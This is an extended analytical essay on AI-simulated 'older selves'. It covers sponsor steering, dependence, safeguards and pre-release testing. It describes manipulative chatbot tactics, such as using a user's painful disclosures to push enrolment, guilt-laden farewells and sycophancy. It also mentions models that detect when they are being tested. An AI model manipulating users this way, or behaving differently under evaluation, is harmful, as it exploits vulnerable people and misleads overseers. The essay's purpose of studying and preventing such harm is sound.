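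The tool shows Leila one older self, who took the degree and now sits in a book-lined office. It tells her that the degree was hard but changed her life, and that her father wept at the graduation. When she types that she has to go, it replies that there is one thing it wishes it had known about the fees. The university is offering a discount that ends on Friday.

Each part has an innocent explanation: the designer wanted an attractive background, the model built the graduation scene from Leila's own answers, and the discount is real. But the discount is the only thing she can check. The scene with her father, which nobody at the university needs to have written, uses the most painful thing she told the tool and appears just as the university wants her to sign.

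The university also knows which way Leila was leaning. *Annie, Are You Okay?* warns that asking people for their starting position reveals whose views could shift the most, which is valuable to anyone who wants to persuade them. The tool could show the story with the weeping father only to applicants who don't already want the degree, and show the others a plain story.

Even a small effect could pay for all this. In the decision trial, the share of people who moved to option A was about 10 percentage points higher after meeting the older self who had chosen it than in the control group. That estimate is very uncertain, but if it were right and only a tenth of those extra people enrolled, the university would gain about ten students and $600,000 in fees for every 1,000 undecided visitors.

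In a fairer version, Leila meets one older self who took the promotion and one who took the degree, and each describes an ordinary difficulty. Neither mentions her father. Fees, completion rates and graduates' earnings appear on a separate page under the university's name. The conversation ends when she says goodbye, and the university never sees her answers. If the university then stops paying for the tool, it may have wanted it mainly to steer people into enrolling.

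A bank is a more mixed case, since many of its customers would benefit from saving more. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More ...* notes the researchers' concern that someone could program an older self to promote specific investments. An older self who is glad she saved could be acceptable if the bank's sponsorship is clear. But it is not acceptable for her to say she is glad she chose the bank's own fund, because a cheaper fund might have left her with more. The bank could sponsor the message about saving and let customers choose a product on a page that compares fees.

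### How well the safeguards work

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for protecting users' autonomy:

- Show several futures by default, and tell users when they are seeing only one.
- Make clear that each future is a hypothetical simulation.
- Let users contest and correct the story.
- Support users' own thinking without replacing it.

They argue that showing several futures increases people's engagement with a decision without biasing them towards either side. But people who met both older selves switched about three times as often as the control group, so even a balanced presentation affected their choices. With only 13 people switching, the trial also can't rule out a bias towards one option. Seeing both futures may have helped people weigh the trade-offs, as UCLA Anderson Review suggests, but the trial didn't measure how well anyone reasoned. Seeing two happy futures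 in a row could also have unsettled people who had already made a sensible choice.

Showing both futures is better than showing one because the user sees the alternative, but a fair comparison also requires similar settings, similar speaking time and comparable difficulties. A tester can enter the same decision twice with the order of the two options swapped, and check whether either story becomes warmer or longer. The program should also let the user keep her original choice or postpone the decision.

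The third option needs its own rule because users expect the software to choose it, so a sponsor could easily hide its own course or employer there. The software should first show the suggestion as plain text, next to the answers that led to it. A user who isn't interested can then decline it before meeting an older self who is delighted with it.

Simulations need to present the future as hypothetical, but the billboard experiment gives little reason to rely on that framing. The timing of a notice may matter more. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a just-in-time warning. A simulation should therefore name its sponsor both on the first page and beside any sentence that involves the sponsor's interests.

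*Annie, Are You Okay?* goes further and recommends that an AI adviser reveal which outcome it is advocating, whose goal that serves, and how the user's personal information changed the argument. A notice to Leila might read: "The university pays for this tool. We mentioned your father because you wrote about him." Most sponsors would probably remove the mention of her father from the argument rather than show her that notice.

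Letting users correct the story protects them from false details, but not from omissions. Leila can correct her father's name, but she may not notice that the story leaves out the promotion. Editing could also make the story more persuasive. In one of Ahn and Bailenson's 2011 experiments, interactivity made a virtual self more influential. Users who help write their older selves may therefore believe them more, though nobody has tested this. The program could offer a second button, next to the edit button, that lists the best reasons against the option being shown.

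Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the principle about users' own thinking with their finding that people who felt more agency beforehand were more likely to switch, but that result was marginal (p = 0.062). A stronger but more worrying result from the same analysis is that people who switched ended the session with a lower sense of agency than otherwise similar people who didn't (p = 0.014). Changing their minds may have unsettled them, or they may have felt pushed. Neither result is secure, because the analysis used many variables for only 192 people, but anyone repeating the trial should ask the people who switched why they did.

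Some users want the program to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which people repeatedly asked an AI what to do about money, relationships or medical treatment, and accepted its plans without forming a judgement of their own. A simulated older self would receive the same requests. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers kept the simulated older selves from making suggestions. This helps, but a character who took the job and has been happy for 30 years still implies that the user should take it. If a user asks what to do, the program could leave the role and ask which reason matters most to her.

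Banning phrases is the weakest safeguard. A filter can catch "please don't leave me", but "one more thing" is harmless in most conversations and was the most effective line in the farewell experiments. Controlling what happens at particular moments is more reliable. When the user says goodbye, the software can replace the character with a fixed farewell that contains no questions or new information, then close the chat. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 replies, which suggests that an app can avoid them, although its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

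Not using the older self to sell things is the strongest protection because it works even if the user notices nothing. A contract can bar sponsors from editing the prompts, seeing users' answers, or paying according to what users choose. The software can also block the names of sponsors and their products from the life stories. These measures would have prevented most, but not all, of what happened to Leila. A language model's stories may favour graduate school even when no one has paid for that, so the operator still has to swap the options and compare the stories.

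## Preventing emotional dependence

One conversation can be enough to steer a user, but dependence takes weeks or months to develop. No known study has measured it in people who talk to a simulated older self. Each MIT Media Lab trial lasted one session, and the longest test with a language model is the one-week study by Dechant and colleagues. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that people might grow attached to such a system after weeks or months of use, as some users of companion chatbots do. Albrecht and colleagues call for field studies of how users' trust in the older self and identification with it change over time.

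Students had more time to form a habit of using FutureU's scripted older self. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self*, the researchers asked them to open the app for about five minutes a day for three weeks. According to the trial's protocol, *A future orientation intervention delivered through a smartphone application and virtual reality*, each student received a notification from their future self roughly every other day. When the student touched the avatar's finger on the screen, the app produced a pulse and the blurred face came into focus.

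An earlier protocol, *Stimulating a future-oriented mindset and goal attainment through a smartphone-based intervention*, states that the developers expected students to make the future self part of their own identity. This makes dependence hard to measure, because the app is meant to make students feel close to their older selves. A student who often thinks about her life at 30 has probably benefited, but if she can't get through a quarrel with her mother without opening the app, she may have a problem. Researchers therefore need to ask about closeness to the future self separately from reliance on the software.

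### What companion chatbot research shows

Most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary chatbots, and much of the recent work builds on a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured dependence with a questionnaire about how distressed participants felt without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

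In a month-long chatbot trial, dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and socialising less by the end of the month. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of use raised dependence.

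The randomised comparisons are more informative. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics ended up less dependent than people who could discuss anything, and voice users ended up less dependent than text users. These differences were small (coefficients of 0.06 to 0.11) and faded among people who talked longer each day.

Repeated conversations alone seem to make people feel closer to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept nothing from earlier days, another used summaries of previous conversations, and a third used a summary of a long questionnaire. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and the researchers found no difference between the three versions.

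The questionnaire version most resembles a simulated older self, although it had no aged face or invented past. After five days, users of the other two versions felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, but users of the questionnaire version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice drawn from a file feels recognisably machine-like, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a person. If they are right, a character that presents the same file as its own memories would lose this protection.

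Feeling closer to a chatbot doesn't necessarily lead to dependence. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependence didn't rise measurably in either group.

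Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these 149 people a year later about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of their lives. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. The five weeks of assigned use had left no detectable difference between the groups.

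This is reassuring, but the survey may have missed those most at risk, because people who didn't return for the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition. Suh and colleagues also left out the two questions closest to emotional dependence, about distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, because a separate dependence questionnaire covered them.

People who had wanted AI for company reported more problematic use a year later. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of that link, compared with 22% for frequency of use. The pattern also held for people who had mainly wanted information or new skills, so a careers tool isn't automatically safe. However, the finding is partly circular, because the original scale counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a symptom of problematic use, and the researchers measured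 purpose and problems in the same survey.

### Less time with other people

A chatbot can also draw people away from others without making them feel dependent. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whether the same 981 people would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The topic of the daily conversations made a large difference.

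| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Participants with personal topics shifted most towards preferring AI, yet they ended less dependent than the free-choice group. Someone can get used to confiding in a chatbot without being upset when it isn't there. Conversations with a simulated older self are nearly always personal, so an operator who measures only distress could miss a growing preference for confiding in AI. The shift was in stated preferences, though, and nobody checked whom participants actually turned to.

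The best null result comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good. The Replika group also had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have encouraged people to seek others out, or it may have left them feeling something was missing.

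Three weeks may be too short to see any harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. A quarter of them had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

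Users who were more engaged with Character.AI at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The combined link was very small, about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of engagement. Early engagement had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured companion use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so a bad year could explain all three. Most of the original participants did not return for it.

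Small studies can also miss rare but serious cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. At OpenAI's rate, about a million of them would show such signs. A trial of 981 people would include one or two such users, and the decision trial's 192 participants would probably include none. OpenAI's estimate depends on how it classified conversations. It also concerns a general-purpose assistant, and the rate for a product built around a relationship could be much higher.

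### Is an older self more dangerous than a companion?

A simulated older self may encourage emotional dependence by approving of the user. In the 28-day trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, and the odds roughly doubled with each additional standard deviation of validation. However, these people may also have said more that called for validation. A contented older self can validate more than a user's feelings, because it can imply that her whole life will make sense.

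The older self also starts with intimate material that a companion chatbot might take months to collect, including the user's low point. It speaks with the authority of someone who has supposedly lived the user's life, and Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. A user can compare a companion chatbot with her friends, but no human can compete with the older self, because she will never meet another 60-year-old version of herself who disagrees with it.

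A simulated older self can be limited to helping with one decision in one session, whereas a companion has no natural end point. Its conversations are about the user's own life, so a good one gives her something to do afterward. The students who gradually stopped texting Future Me may have run out of questions about their future.

Neither argument is complete, and the two sides are largely describing different products. Even one session can change preferences. In Shi and colleagues' laboratory experiments, 70.1% of people who had discussed an emotional experience with an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. A subscription app with reminders and streaks, such as MyFutureSelf, loses the advantage of having a narrow purpose. The evidence on repeated use suggests that the number of sessions matters at least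 as much as the character, but no study has varied both.

A trial could help show whether emotional dependence comes from the older-self role or from frequent use. Researchers would randomly assign people to a simulated older self or a plain chatbot given the same questionnaire answers, and to one session, four sessions or daily use. Another group would write letters. After three months, the researchers would take the chatbot away for two weeks and record how people felt, whom they asked for help and how much time they spent with others. If the older-self users coped worse than the plain-chatbot users after the same number of sessions, the role itself would be the problem. If only the daily users coped badly, whichever chatbot they had, limiting sessions would be enough.

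The questionnaires need improving before the trial. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current measures of AI dependence don't match young adults' own judgement of whether they are dependent. Researchers should therefore also ask participants to say in their own words whether they think they are dependent.

### Six limits and their costs

Nobody has tested any of these limits with a simulated older self. A fixed number of sessions has the best indirect support, because closeness rose with every session regardless of what the chatbot knew about the user. Four 20-minute conversations, a week apart, are a reasonable starting point because they leave the user time to try something in between. The limit will sometimes stop a user at a bad moment. Users can also get around it by recreating their older self in an ordinary chatbot without a session limit. A company that charges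 by the week will earn less from users who stop after the last session.

The user should know the date of the last session before the first one begins. Suh and colleagues cite research in which disruptions to an established companion left users feeling distressed, rejected or bereaved, so a surprise ending could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In the last session, the user can write down what she wants to keep, and the software can close with the fixed farewell described earlier. Even a planned ending may feel like a loss. "I won't be here any more" from a user's 60-year-old self could sound like a prediction of her death, so "The program ends today" is better wording.

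The older self shouldn't contact the user first, as it did in FutureU. *Putting situational affordances in an intervention context* describes daily notifications from the app in addition to the older self's messages. The notifications were useful because people forget, and fewer users will finish a programme without them. The service can instead let the user add the sessions to her own calendar. If it must send a reminder, it should send a plain message about the appointment, without the aged face or the words "I've been thinking about you".

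Deleting conversations between sessions protects privacy but probably does little to prevent attachment, since people in the DeepMind study felt as close to a chatbot without memory as to one with it. Memory did seem to encourage disclosure, because the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had it. Without memory, the user has to repeat herself, which is unpleasant if the subject is painful, and the older self may contradict what it told her last week. A compromise is to keep the life story she has edited and delete the conversations.

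Each session can end with a small task involving another person, such as asking a former colleague about her job. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots should encourage users to contact people when a conversation turns emotional. The Character.AI results are consistent with this advice, though they can't show that more time with people would have improved anyone's wellbeing. Some users have nobody to ask, and some families make things worse, so the user should choose the person and be free to skip the task. The next session shouldn't depend on completing it, because the loneliest users would then lose access or lie about having done the task.

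Repeated requests for reassurance are the hardest pattern of use to limit. A user cannot check the answer to "Will I be happy?", so the comfort may wear off and she may ask again. The first time, the program can say that nobody knows and ask what prompted the question. The second time, it can point out that she has asked before. The third time, it can stop playing her older self and suggest someone she could talk to. A language model will sometimes mistake a request for clarification for a repeated question, and some users will feel that the program refused to comfort them. The safety check described earlier must still come before any of these steps.

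This limit also conflicts with deleting conversations, since the software can't detect a question repeated from last week without some record of it. It can instead store a short label, such as "asked about loneliness: 3", show it to the user, and delete it after the final session.

An operator with few resources should start with the session limit and the planned ending, because neither requires a model to judge the user's state of mind and both work even when the user hides how she feels.

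### Warning signs in use

Frequent use alone is a poor sign of dependence. Suh and colleagues cite a warning against calling heavy technology use problematic when the user remains in control and the rest of her life is unaffected. A change in why she uses the simulation is more informative, particularly a shift from asking practical questions to seeking comfort. Nobody has validated the signs below for simulated older selves, and each can have an innocent explanation.

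| Sign | It could also mean | What the service can do |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the page several times between sessions | She forgot the date | Show the date and her own notes, without the character |
| She asks the same question in new words | The first answer was unclear | Ask what she still wants to know |
| A careers user now mostly asks for comfort | She had a bad week | Ask who else knows about it |
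| She says only the older self understands her | She is new in town | Leave the role and offer contact with a person |
| She cancels plans in order to talk to it | She didn't want to go anyway | Ask about the plans, and offer another time for the session |
| She asks to postpone the ending | She hasn't decided yet | Keep the date and refer her to an adviser |

A service can count visits without reading conversations, but most other signs of dependence appear only in the conversations themselves. Software can check for these signs during a session and respond immediately, so the service doesn't have to keep a record of the user's loneliness. This will miss signs that develop slowly, so the service can also ask at the start of each session whether the user has talked to anyone else about the decision.

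### What developers' policies say

The companies whose models power these systems have begun to address emotional reliance. When OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate, it described the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. That month, it added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, telling them to support people's ties to the wider world. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support but says it should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

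Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. None of these policies was written for simulated older selves, and companies revise them often, so an operator should read the current versions.

An operator also can't assume that the model will still follow its general guidance once it is given the operator's prompt. A model told to play a loving 60-year-old and never leave the role may stop suggesting that the user call a friend. To test for this, the operator can send the finished character 100 variations of "You're the only one I can talk to" and count how many replies mention anybody else.

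### Four weeks with the limits in place

Noor, an invented user, is 24 and has moved to a new city to work in a laboratory. She wonders whether to retrain as a physiotherapist. Her former university's careers office offers four 20-minute conversations with a simulation of her older self, one every Monday. She passes the screening questions and sees the date of the last session before she uploads anything.

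In the first week, the older self describes working in a rehabilitation clinic and finding the first year exhausting. The software closes the conversation after 20 minutes, although Noor has more questions. For her task, she decides to message a former classmate who became a physiotherapist. On Wednesday night, after a bad day at work, she opens the page again and finds the date of the next session, her own notes and a crisis number, but not the character. The service sends her no messages all week.

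By the second Monday, the program has deleted the first conversation, and Noor is annoyed that she has to explain again why she dislikes the laboratory. The classmate has replied and invited her to visit the clinic. Noor asks whether she will still be lonely at 60. She asks again a few minutes later, and then asks whether "people stay" in her life. After this third version of the question, the program stops speaking as her older self. It checks that she is safe, tells her that it can't know who will be in her life, and asks who is in it now. She mentions her sister.

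In the third week, Noor hasn't visited the clinic or called her sister. She hardly mentions physiotherapy and says the older self is the only one who understands her. She now asks for comfort rather than career advice, so the program stops playing her older self for the rest of the session and offers her an appointment with a careers adviser, who could also tell her about the university's counselling service. Noor finds this cold and leaves six minutes early, but she books the appointment the next morning.

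In the fourth week, the user asks for another month, but the software keeps the original end date. She spends the session writing a letter to herself at 60, downloads it, and reads a farewell message that contains no questions. She has arranged to visit the clinic on Thursday.

A person who uses a careers office's simulation of her older self can also open an ordinary chatbot and ask it to play her at 60. None of the office's limits apply there, and the office won't know she did so.

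## Testing for harm before and after release

A developer who adopts the session limits, notices, screening questions and farewells from earlier sections still has to find out whether they work.

Testing is safest when it starts with methods that can't hurt anyone. The developer first sends the finished character scripted messages, then has language models play its users. If the character passes, a few volunteers try it under supervision, and then the developer runs a randomised trial with follow-up. Monitoring continues for as long as the service runs. The developer reruns the scripts after any change to the prompt or the model, because fixing one fault can cause another.

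Before seeing any results, the team should decide which ones would stop the release, because people who have spent a year building something can find reasons to accept bad results. The limits below are proposals that nobody has validated for simulated older selves. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Harm | Measure | When | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
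| Unrealistic expectations | Users' estimates of their chance of reaching a goal, compared with the real rate | Before, straight after, three months | The average moves 5 points further from the real rate than in a letter-writing group |
| Distorted self-perception | Self-concept clarity questionnaire, and a list of lives the user can imagine | Before, one week, three months | Clarity falls 0.3 SD more than in the letter group, or only the older-self group's lists shrink |
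| Deception | "How does your older self know what happened?" | Straight after, one week | More than one in ten think it knew or predicted the future |
| Steering | Preferred option | Before, straight after, one month | Choices at one month still follow whichever older self people met |
| Dependence | Dependence questionnaire, and time spent with other people | Before, four weeks, three months | The trial can't rule out a rise of 0.3 SD over a plain chatbot |
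| Distress | Number of people who get worse, and any crisis | Each session, next day, one week | More people get worse than in the control group, or reviewers link one serious event to the system |

The main trials, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues and by Albrecht and colleagues, would have missed most of these harms because they included neither a dependence scale nor a measure of self-concept clarity.

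### Scripted conversations

A scripted test uses fixed user messages, so a tester can compare how two versions of the character respond to the same words. Useful scripts include a goodbye, a request for a prediction, the question "Do I really make it to 60?" and a decision entered twice with the options swapped.

The simulation's replies to the same script vary, so each script needs many runs. If the simulation never pleads with the user to stay in 300 test farewells, the true rate of such pleas is probably below 1%. A 1% rate of bad replies would still be too high for suicidal users, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a bad reply. Both limits apply only to the wording in the scripts.

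Crisis scripts should develop over several messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based theirs on clinical models of how a crisis progresses. In the model they used for suicide, pain and hopelessness lead to a wish to die, the wish grows stronger, and the person becomes capable of an attempt. Other testers could copy this structure but not the scoring, because the scoring model was given each reply without the earlier conversation. It could therefore miss harm that builds up over ten mildly bad replies.

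### Simulated users and the 2026 benchmarks

Testing a character with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and reacts to what the character says, can reveal failures that take time to develop. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions in 1,300 settings. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. Only 16% of the failures in the longest conversations began with the first reply. The simulated users were trying to provoke particular harms, so these figures don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

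*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant benchmark for dependence. Its simulated users gradually treated a chatbot as human, grew attached to it and handed it their decisions. Six of the eight models encouraged the relationship significantly more when users did all three than in a control version where they did none. The two exceptions were Claude models.

Singh and colleagues also had two language models score every conversation. The scorers ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, but their scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. One scorer gave the lowest score, zero, to 52% of replies and the other to 9%. A developer therefore shouldn't use a benchmark's pass mark without checking the scorer against human judgement.

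Reducing a model's flattery can make it colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in ten-message conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share of conversations in which it handled the user's feelings badly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 24.9% with almost no coldness. An older self that has stopped flattering a user may also become dismissive about a low point in the user's life, so testers should score both sycophancy and coldness.

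Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training a model on their scorer's judgements, because it would learn to satisfy the scorer rather than to be honest and kind.

Making a character immersive doesn't make it supportive either. In *CompanionBench* (2026), role-play models ranked near the bottom for emotional companionship despite maximising immersion.

Tests for manipulation need to cover several kinds of decision, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation varied widely with the prompt and the scenario. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative techniques from whether those techniques change what people believe or do. Testers can count the techniques in transcripts, but they need a study with people to measure the effects.

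None of these benchmarks was designed for a simulated older self. To see what the role adds, a developer can run the same conversations with the finished character and with the underlying model under a plain prompt, then compare the results.

Simulated users are also easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration. GPT-5.1, used as a rater, overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that simulated users fail to reproduce some behaviour specific to a particular use. For example, Kinghorn got annoyed about invented children, but a simulated user might never do so.

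*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study, even when the users are randomly assigned to two versions of the product. For example, if the prompt says that a user has chosen to meet her older self, the model may also imagine a more hopeful person, and the tester can't separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of her hopefulness.

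Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn, so good results may not hold after release. Passing these tests is only a reason to begin testing with people.

### How a model comparison rewarded the wrong qualities

Albrecht and colleagues (2025) compared four language models using five simulated participants, with GPT-4 as the scorer. Their study shows how a cheap test can favour the wrong model. Six of its eleven measures were emotions, and four were trust, persuasion, realism and human likeness.

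Suppose a developer uses this test to choose between two models. When the user asks about her exam, one replies that nobody can know the result, and the other describes the day she passed. The second model would probably seem more persuasive and realistic. Two extra points on each of the last four measures would raise its average by 0.73 points. It might also score higher on the emotional measures, because good news is relaxing. The scoring would not penalize it for inventing the result. A developer who chooses every new model this way could end up with a product that gets steadily better at making people believe invented futures.

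The scores are also hard to trust. Claude 4 got 7.00 for human likeness, a quality that simulated raters can greatly overestimate. Qwen 3 averaged only 1.32 with very little variation, which could mean a technical fault. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model matters more than whether people use text, voice or an avatar. But every group in their trial with human participants used Claude 4, so the trial couldn't test that conclusion.

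The developer should first reject any model that invents events from the user's past, states predictions as fact or pleads with her to stay in the conversation. The developer can then compare the remaining models on quality, with careers advisers among the scorers. If a model scores high for persuasion, the developer should test more carefully whether it steers the user.

### From a few volunteers to a randomised trial

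Researchers should first test the system with about 20 to 30 screened adults and have a clinician on call. This trial is meant to find problems and is far too small to measure how common they are. Researchers can watch the sessions and interview everyone a week later to find problems that a satisfaction survey would miss, such as a volunteer repeating a childhood memory the system invented as if it were her own.

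The randomised trial then measures whether the simulated older self causes harm. To check whether users' expectations are realistic, researchers need a goal with a known success rate. By the rough estimate given earlier, 43% of new teachers would still be teaching after ten years. Suppose a group of would-be teachers puts its chances at 60% on average before the session and 75% afterwards. Its average estimate was 17 points too high and is now 32 points too high. One of them may have good reasons for saying 75%, but an average of 75% is justified only if there is evidence that the group differs from other teachers.

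Researchers can't wait ten years to see whether users' predictions come true, so they should also ask users how likely they are to do something that can be checked in three months, such as applying for a course. If users gave themselves a 70% chance on average and 40% applied, they were overconfident. Comparing estimates with actual rates is fairer than treating every rise in confidence as harm, because some people start out too pessimistic.

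Self-concept clarity scores also need careful interpretation. A user who gives up drawing because her simulated older self only talked about biology might score higher than before. Asking her to list the lives she can imagine for herself could reveal that loss.

For distress, researchers should count the people who got worse as well as reporting the average. In the first Future You trial, users' anxiety fell by 0.68 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.52. If the changes followed a bell curve, anxiety rose by more than a point in about 13% of users and about 24% of people who only answered the surveys. Some people will get worse during any study, so researchers need a control group to tell whether the older self made them worse.

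### Choosing the control group

The right control group depends on the question. Comparing the simulation with an exercise in which users write letters to and from their future self shows whether it adds enough benefit to justify its risks. A comparison with a generic chatbot given the same questionnaire answers shows what the face, the invented memories and the role add. Comparing the older self with human advisers shows whether it changes minds more than ordinary help does. The trial should use several advisers because they differ. Advisers can also steer people, so matching their effect doesn't prove that the older self is safe.

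To measure steering, the trial also needs people who think about the decision alone for the same length of time. Without them, researchers can't tell how many users would have changed their minds without the simulation.

Albrecht and colleagues doubt that their generic chatbot was an ideal neutral control. It spoke in a neutral voice, so people who typed to their simulated older self differed from the control group in both the format of the conversation and whom they talked to. The researchers recommend a control that uses the same format and a similarly structured conversation.

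*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows why researchers should measure choices as well as read transcripts. The two researchers gave 1,500 people decisions about money, public policy and other subjects, asked which way they were leaning, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the chatbot than people with opposite leanings who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

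This result is encouraging for ordinary AI advice, but it may not apply to a simulated older self. Choices became more similar when the chatbot stated more objective facts, whereas the facts a simulated older self gives are mostly invented.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. In the first trial of Future You, 73 people used it. Even if none of them had become dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% (3 ÷ 73).

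Showing that the system increases a harm takes far more people. The number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate in the control group and *p*₂ the rate among users of the older self. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The first part of the formula comes to 7.84.

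| Rise to detect | Sum in square brackets | Divided by the squared difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 18% | 0.2212 | 22.1 | about 175 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0295 | 295 | about 2,300 |
| 0.15% to 0.30% | 0.00449 | 1,995 | about 15,600 |

The first row is close to the shift towards option A in the decision trial, which had fewer than 40 people per group. The last row starts from OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show heightened attachment in a given week. If the team expects a fifth of participants to drop out, it should divide these numbers by 0.8.

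A small team can't run a trial with 31,000 people, but it can measure changes on a scale, which takes fewer people than counting rare cases. If there is no real difference between the groups, a trial with 175 people in each has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 0.3 SD rise in dependence. The simulation passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 0.3 SD, so a statistically nonsignificant result isn't enough.

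Small teams can look for rare, serious cases by using the same questionnaires and combining their data. Ten universities, each with 250 people per group, would have enough participants to detect a rise in the rate of such cases from 1% to 2%. A team can also reduce the risk it has to test for by offering text only, limiting the number of sessions and leaving out sponsors. Its report should state the highest rate of harm the study couldn't rule out.

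Testing for many harms will produce some false alarms. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, even if the system is harmless. Pausing and repeating the test is better than setting a stricter threshold that misses real harm.

### Why popularity doesn't show safety

Users may rate a session highly because it flattered them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on earlier users' preferences, but this training had also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship. In the Conlon and Schwardmann experiment, however, people liked a chatbot less when the researchers made it much more sycophantic, so a high rating could reflect either more flattery or less.

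Engagement is just as ambiguous. In Albrecht and colleagues' trial, people who felt more engaged gained more continuity with their future selves. But in the farewell experiments, many people kept sending messages although they still wanted to leave. Message counts can't distinguish these cases. User ratings may also miss people who were hurt, because they may have stopped using the service before being asked for a rating.

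### Monitoring after release

The operator can admit users in stages. If the first 300 users have no serious cases, a rate above 1% is unlikely; with none among 2,000, so is a rate above about 0.15%. These estimates hold only if the operator follows up with nearly everyone, including people who left early.

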